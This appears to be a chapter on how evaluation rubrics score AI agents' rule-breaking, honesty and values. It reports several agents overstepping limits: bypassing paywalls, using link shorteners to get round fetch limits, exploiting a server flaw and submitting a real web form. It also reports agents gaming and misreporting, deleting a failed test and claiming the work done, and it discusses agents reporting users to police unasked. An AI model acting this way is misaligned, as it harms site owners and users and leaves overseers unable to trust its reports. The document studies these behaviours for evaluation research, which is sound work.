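METR's results show that a benchmark can differ from an expert's verdict for several reasons, only some of which are errors in the benchmark. When a patch passes the tests without fixing the bug, the tests are at fault. If the patch fixes the bug in clumsy code and a maintainer rejects it, the tests may have worked as intended, because they weren't designed to detect clumsy code. And when a maintainer rejects a human patch that the project once merged, the maintainer may be mistaken, the project's standards may have changed, or the original decision may have been too generous. All of these widen the gap between test results and maintainers' verdicts, and the size of the gap alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

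Close agreement would not prove that the scores are accurate either. If the people who wrote the rubric and the graders all prefer a polished report without checking its figures, the score and the verdict will agree even when the figures are wrong. The consulting benchmark had a more basic form of this problem because it based both its score and its acceptance decision on the same ratings.

The right standard also depends on how the work will be used. A scientist who needs a script for one afternoon could reasonably trust the tests and ignore the maintainers' complaints about style. The maintainers of scikit-learn have to keep a patch working for years, so hard-to-read code makes more work for them even if it runs correctly today.

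A second opinion can show whether a rejection was one reviewer's quirk, but finding out whether it was justified requires seeing what happens after the patch is merged. A research team could merge patches that had passed the tests, both those maintainers accepted and those they rejected, into copies of a project. Developers who did not know the verdicts would then build new features on top. If the rejected patches led to more bugs or slower work than the accepted ones, the maintainers saw a real problem that the tests missed. If they made no difference, the rejections were probably a matter of taste.

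## How rubrics score rule-breaking, safety and values

A maintainer reviewing a patch sees the finished code but usually not the steps that produced it. Some evaluations test those steps, including whether an agent stayed within its permissions, told the truth about its work, or put one person's interests ahead of another's. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) sums up the question as "did the model do the right thing?" It also points out that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means the model scored better on tests somebody built. The people who wrote those tests decided what counted as the right thing.

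### What the final result leaves out

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in 21,730 runs. They used GPT-5 to search the logs of 2,184 runs from four of the benchmarks for shortcuts, failures to follow instructions and serious mistakes.

The most alarming mistakes came from τ-bench's simulated airline. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. An agent running GPT-5 also completed a purchase with the wrong payment method. The team found in the logs that the agent software included examples from the test, so they discarded all of that software's scores. The mistakes still happened, but they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent would make them.

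Kapoor and colleagues note that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details while failing the task. Outcome-only scoring can even favour the less careful agent. AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, tells agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because its confidence was low, which reduced its accuracy. Other agents guessed from common patterns and scored higher.

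Many successful runs also broke instructions. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 flagged 44.7% of the successful runs for this and 67.0% of the failed ones. In a typical case, an agent said a bar had wheelchair access without checking any source. Human reviewers checked 49 of the flagged runs and agreed with 87% of the flags, so the real share may be somewhat lower, unless GPT-5 also missed many cases.

In eight cases, agents found the answer to an AssistantBench question online, either in the benchmark's published dataset or in a research paper. The team describes this as searching for the benchmark instead of solving the task. In the three cases it prints, though, the agents seem to have come across the material during ordinary web searches, and two of them did not use it. A criterion against cheating therefore has to specify whether finding the answer is a violation or only using it.

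Rule-breaking can have more serious consequences when an agent is using real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

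At least two of these behaviours could raise an outcome score. If a task asks for a figure and the agent gets it from behind a paywall, the figure is as correct as one the user paid for. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That protects website owners, but the company must now study the same behaviour on simulated sites.

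### Making a violation cost more than it earns

Rubric authors can deduct points for violations, use a gate that sets the task score to zero when a violation occurs, or report violations separately from the score. Deductions are the easiest to add to an existing rubric, but if a deduction is small, an agent may still score higher by breaking the rule than by following it.

Suppose an agent has to compile market figures, and some of them are behind a paywall. The rubric has 20 points, 8 of which depend on the paywalled figures. An agent that stops at the paywall and tells the user earns 12. An agent that gets around the paywall earns 20 minus the deduction, so a deduction of 5 leaves it with 15 points and a three-point lead over the honest agent. If breaking the rule gains g points, the deduction d must satisfy

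d > g

This assumes that the judge notices every violation. If it notices only a share q of them, the average deduction is q × d, and the condition becomes

d > g / q

For the plain model judge that Ye and colleagues tested, q was 0.56, so the deduction in the example would have to exceed 14.3 points.

A gate takes away the whole score when the judge notices the violation and nothing when it doesn't. With T points available, an agent that breaks the rule averages (1 − q) × T, while an honest one earns T − g. The gate therefore makes honesty pay only if

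q > g / T

| Points behind the paywall | Score for stopping | Break-even deduction, judge notices all violations | Break-even deduction, judge notices 56% | Average score for violating, gate and 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 14.3 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | 21.4 | 8.8 |

In the last row, an agent gains by violating the rule even with a gate. A larger deduction would fix this only if scores could fall below zero. DeliverBench raises negative totals to zero, and under a rule like that no deduction would be large enough.

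A violation that raises an agent's score is likely to become more common, even if the agent doesn't see the rubric, because developers choose between versions of an agent by their scores and some train agents on those scores.

The rubric's author can also reduce what an agent gains from the violation. Suppose 6 of the 8 points go to any agent that either obtains the figures legitimately or says clearly which ones are missing and why. The honest agent then earns 18. An agent that gets around the paywall loses those 6 points if the judge notices, and gains only 2 points over the honest agent if the judge doesn't. Similarly, under Rosset and colleagues' process criteria for computer-use agents, an agent that a website has blocked gets full marks.

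### Counting violations separately

Even a gate that is always enforced can have little effect on a headline score. Suppose agent X scores 82% on each of 100 tasks and never breaks a rule. Agent Y scores 85% on 98 tasks and leaks private data on the other two, where the gate sets its score to zero. Y still ranks first, averaging 83.3% to X's 82%. A company that would dismiss an employee for either leak would want to see the number of leaks reported beside the average.

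Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reports violations this way, with no overall score. The study comes from Transluce, which makes Docent, the tool Kapoor and colleagues used to search their logs. It covers two behaviours in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Overselling is when an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is. Monitor evasion is when an agent weakens the checks on its work without the user's permission. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests.

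For each session, a model judge decides whether the behaviour occurred, whether that decision was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case is severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching users. Claude Fable drafted the judge's rubrics from descriptions and examples, and people rewrote them where necessary.

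| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset (SWE-chat) | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own use | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's summary gives a rate of around 2% for each behaviour, which is the rate in the public dataset. Across both collections, the rate is about 1%. The sessions come from different users, projects and models, so the gap between the rows could have many causes, and Zhang warns against using the data to compare models.

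With separate reporting, the rubric's author doesn't have to decide how many formatting points a deleted test is worth. The author must still define "severe", and that definition works like a weight because it determines which cases count toward the headline figure. If the definition had excluded unreviewed code sent to users, the rate of severe monitor evasion might have been much lower.

### Rules that a judge overlooks

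Every method of counting violations depends on the judge noticing them, and a long list of rules makes that less likely. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers against one rule at a time and then against a larger set that contained the same rule. In one case, a parent asks whether it is safe to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. The answer calls it generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks and doesn't mention seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the answer broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given that rule alone, but found no violations when it was given the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

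The inconsistency was almost always towards leniency, and it grew with the number of rules for every model tested. Asking the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did.

In the paywall example, if q fell from 80% to 40%, the break-even deduction would rise from 10 points to 20. Adding rules to a judge's instructions may therefore weaken the existing ones. Checking the most serious rules one at a time costs more but seems worthwhile for any rule that acts as a gate.

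### Scoring two values against each other

Some rubrics describe an agent's priorities without scoring any of them as a violation. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks in which two values favour different actions. The values come from 28 psychological systems, such as theories of personality and of moral foundations. In each task, the agent works in one of 394 simulated environments with tools and data, and the task description never mentions the conflict.

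For each task, a model wrote two example runs, one favouring each value, with checkpoints where the behaviour would visibly differ. A model then turned the checkpoints into two lists of criteria, following general principles the team had designed by hand. Psychologists proofread the criteria and rewrote faulty ones. The judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, with a description of observable behaviour for each score. Each criterion also has a whole-number weight from 1 to 5, based on how observable the behaviour is, how well it distinguishes the two values, and how much it affects the outcome. A behaviour can therefore get a high weight because it is good evidence of a value, even if it isn't especially important morally.

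An agent's adherence to a value on one task is calculated by dividing each score on that value's criteria by 2, taking the weighted share, and putting the result on a fixed scale. The following example uses a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose an agent is arranging care for a user's father and finds a private email explaining why the user's sister can't help. One list of criteria measures respect for privacy, and the other measures family loyalty.

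| Value | First criterion | Second criterion | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | weight 4, score 2 | weight 3, score 0 | 5.7 |
| Family loyalty | weight 3, score 2 | weight 2, score 0 | 6.0 |

The agent appears to put loyalty first. If the first privacy criterion had a weight of 5 instead of 4, adherence to privacy would be 6.25, and the same run would count as putting privacy first.

Dong and colleagues treat each such comparison as one preference and combine the preferences with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from match results. The model gives each value a strength, θ, and the chance that value v wins against value u is θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ), so a value with three times another's strength should win 75% of the time. Errors in individual weights may largely cancel out over many tasks, but a consistent bias in the rubric-writing model, such as giving privacy criteria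 low weights, would not.

The 14 models tested had similar priorities. In a system of everyday values, privacy ranked in the bottom two for all 14, and family loyalty ranked in the top two for ten. On moral foundations, the models' average adherence scores ranged from 5.94 to 6.27. Dong and colleagues conclude that agents' values have become homogeneous. The models may well be alike, but they also all faced the same tasks and criteria. If privacy criteria were harder to meet, privacy would rank low for every model. The team could test this by having people do a sample of the tasks, or by having a second model write the rubrics.

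The results also depended on the software around the model, and even more on instructions built into the agent as "skills". A value profile therefore describes the whole agent, and a published profile may no longer apply if a company changes its agent's instructions.

### Moral reasoning without an agent

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark whose team includes researchers from Scale AI, scores moral reasoning in text. Some of its 1,000 scenarios cast the model as an agent, for example one that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. But the model only writes about the dilemma, so the scores do not show what it would do if it could act. When Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, the models showed clearly different priorities in the two formats, so a model's written answers may not match its actions.

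For *MOREBENCH*, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria. One expert wrote each rubric, and a second could add to it and edit it. Each criterion has a nonzero weight from −3 to 3.

| Weight | Meaning | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Critically important | 32.8% |
| 2 | Important | 45.9% |
| 1 | Slightly important | 12.6% |
| −1 | Slightly detrimental | 0.7% |
| −2 | Detrimental | 2.4% |
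| −3 | Critically detrimental | 5.5% |

The main results score the model's reasoning before its final answer, or a summary of the reasoning where the developer doesn't release it. According to the team's description, a response should score 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse. That amounts to

score = 100 × (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

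with the minus signs ignored. The formula printed in the paper does not match this description. It runs from −1 to 1, and it multiplies each weight by its own sign, which turns the penalties into rewards if one reads it literally. The team probably scored the responses as described, but anyone who copies the formula should check it first.

Negative criteria make up about 10% of the total weight, so a response that made every good point and every listed mistake would still score about 90. In a rubric of average length, a critically detrimental fault lowers the score by about 6 points out of 100, the same as omitting one critically important consideration. This weighting may suit a test of how fully a model thinks, where raising a bad idea and leaving out a stakeholder can be comparable faults, but the penalty would be far too small for an agent that would carry out the bad idea.

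The team also checked whether the rubrics favoured one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored nearly the same (0.53 and 0.55). The sample is too small to rule out a slight bias, but the result suggests that a rubric can reward careful reasoning without requiring a particular conclusion.

### Petri and its scored dimensions

Petri is an open tool for finding troubling behaviour in any language model. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other developers would see its results as neutral. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, Petri now comes with more than 170 seeds, short descriptions of situations to test. An auditor model turns a seed into a scenario, plays the user and simulates the tools, and it can rewind the conversation to try another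 approach. A judge model then rates the transcript on a list of dimensions.

In December 2025, HackerNoon reported that the default list had 36 dimensions, including unprompted whistleblowing. Others cover deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with harmful requests. The list reflects what Anthropic's alignment researchers worried about. Anthropic explained that its original purpose was to help researchers quickly find the transcripts most worth reading. Users can replace the list, and the tutorial *Customize judge* shows how to score only deception, attempts to escape oversight, and potential for harm, each defined in a single line.

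Ratings made for sorting transcripts have since become a way to compare models. The reference page *Petri* describes tests of Claude Mythos Preview that used 362 seeds and three judges from different companies, with ratings averaged over all seeds and judges for each of six main dimensions. Using judges from several companies should limit the effect of any one model rating its own work leniently. But the average gives every seed the same weight, so the number of seeds on a subject determines how much that subject counts. If 30 of the 362 seeds concerned whistleblowing, that subject would make up about 8% of the average on every dimension, whether or not it mattered that much in real use.

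Agents may also respond to what they think a test rewards. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved well only when tested. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

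A low safety score can therefore mean that the agent misread the test. Anthropic has tried to make Petri's scenarios more realistic, first in *Petri 2.0* (2026) and then with an add-on to the third version that uses a model's real instructions and software. More realism should help, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do when it sees a warning.

### Refusing, asking and reporting

Rubrics differ most visibly in how they score agents that discover wrongdoing. When Anthropic released Petri, it listed whistleblowing and deception among the misaligned behaviours the tool had drawn out of models. A later set of case studies by Anthropic counts both assisting fraud and coaching a whistleblower as failures. Someone whose pension fund was defrauded, however, might consider it a failure for the agent to keep quiet.

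Suppose an agent has to pay a company's suppliers and finds two invoices that look forged. The rubric gives 4 points for paying the genuine invoices, 3 for holding the suspicious ones and 3 for telling the user about them. A fourth criterion concerns reporting the matter to the police without permission. The columns show the score as a fraction of the positive points available if that criterion is worth −5, 0 or 5 points.

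| What the agent does | Reporting costs 5 | Reporting has no effect | Reporting earns 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays every invoice | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Pays the genuine ones, holds the others and asks the user | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Refuses the whole task and explains why | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Pays the genuine ones, holds the others and goes straight to the police | 20% | 70% | 80% |

The agent that calls the police ranks last, second or first, depending on one criterion. Someone defending the first column might argue that an agent sees only part of the evidence and could accuse an innocent supplier. Someone defending the third might argue that the user could be the forger, in which case asking would only warn them. More testing of agents can't settle this disagreement, though data on how often agents wrongly suspect fraud would help. If most of their suspicions were mistaken, the third column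 would be hard to defend.

Refusing a request may be what the developer wanted if the request is dangerous, but it fails the user if the request is harmless. The rubric's author also has to specify which actions need permission, because a criterion that rewards asking in every case would favour an agent that asks before every payment.

### One published standard or several weightings

A single published standard makes scores comparable and prevents a developer from choosing the weighting that gives its own agent the best score. It also lets users know what to expect. If a company has published rules for its models, as OpenAI has in its Model Spec, outsiders can test the models against those rules without first agreeing on ethics.

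A single standard can produce one score that hides disagreement about what should count. Moving Petri to a nonprofit removes an obvious conflict of interest, but a neutral organisation still has to decide whether whistleblowing belongs in the rubric. Mistakes in a widely used standard would also spread to every agent trained to do well on it.

The second part of *MOREBENCH* reports separately how well models reason under five moral theories, including Kant's ethics of duty and Bentham's utilitarianism. Experts wrote the rubrics for its 150 scenarios. Models did better with some theories than others, and they favoured Kant's and Bentham's in particular. An average over all five would have hidden these differences. However, a developer with five scores can advertise the best one. Evaluators can limit this by choosing the weightings before the runs and always publishing all of them.

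Evaluators can combine the two approaches by sharing the parts that don't depend on priorities. They could agree on the criteria, the evidence the judge sees and what counts as severe, then publish every verdict and let each organisation apply its own weights, as research archives can with ReproScore.

An organisation that uses an agent shouldn't decide alone how heavily to weight violations that harm outsiders. It can reasonably decide how much it cares about polite emails, but not that getting around a paywall is a minor fault, because the website owner bears the harm. If only the agent's users chose the weights, they would probably treat it as minor. A common rule and a separate public count of such violations protect people who have no say in the weights.
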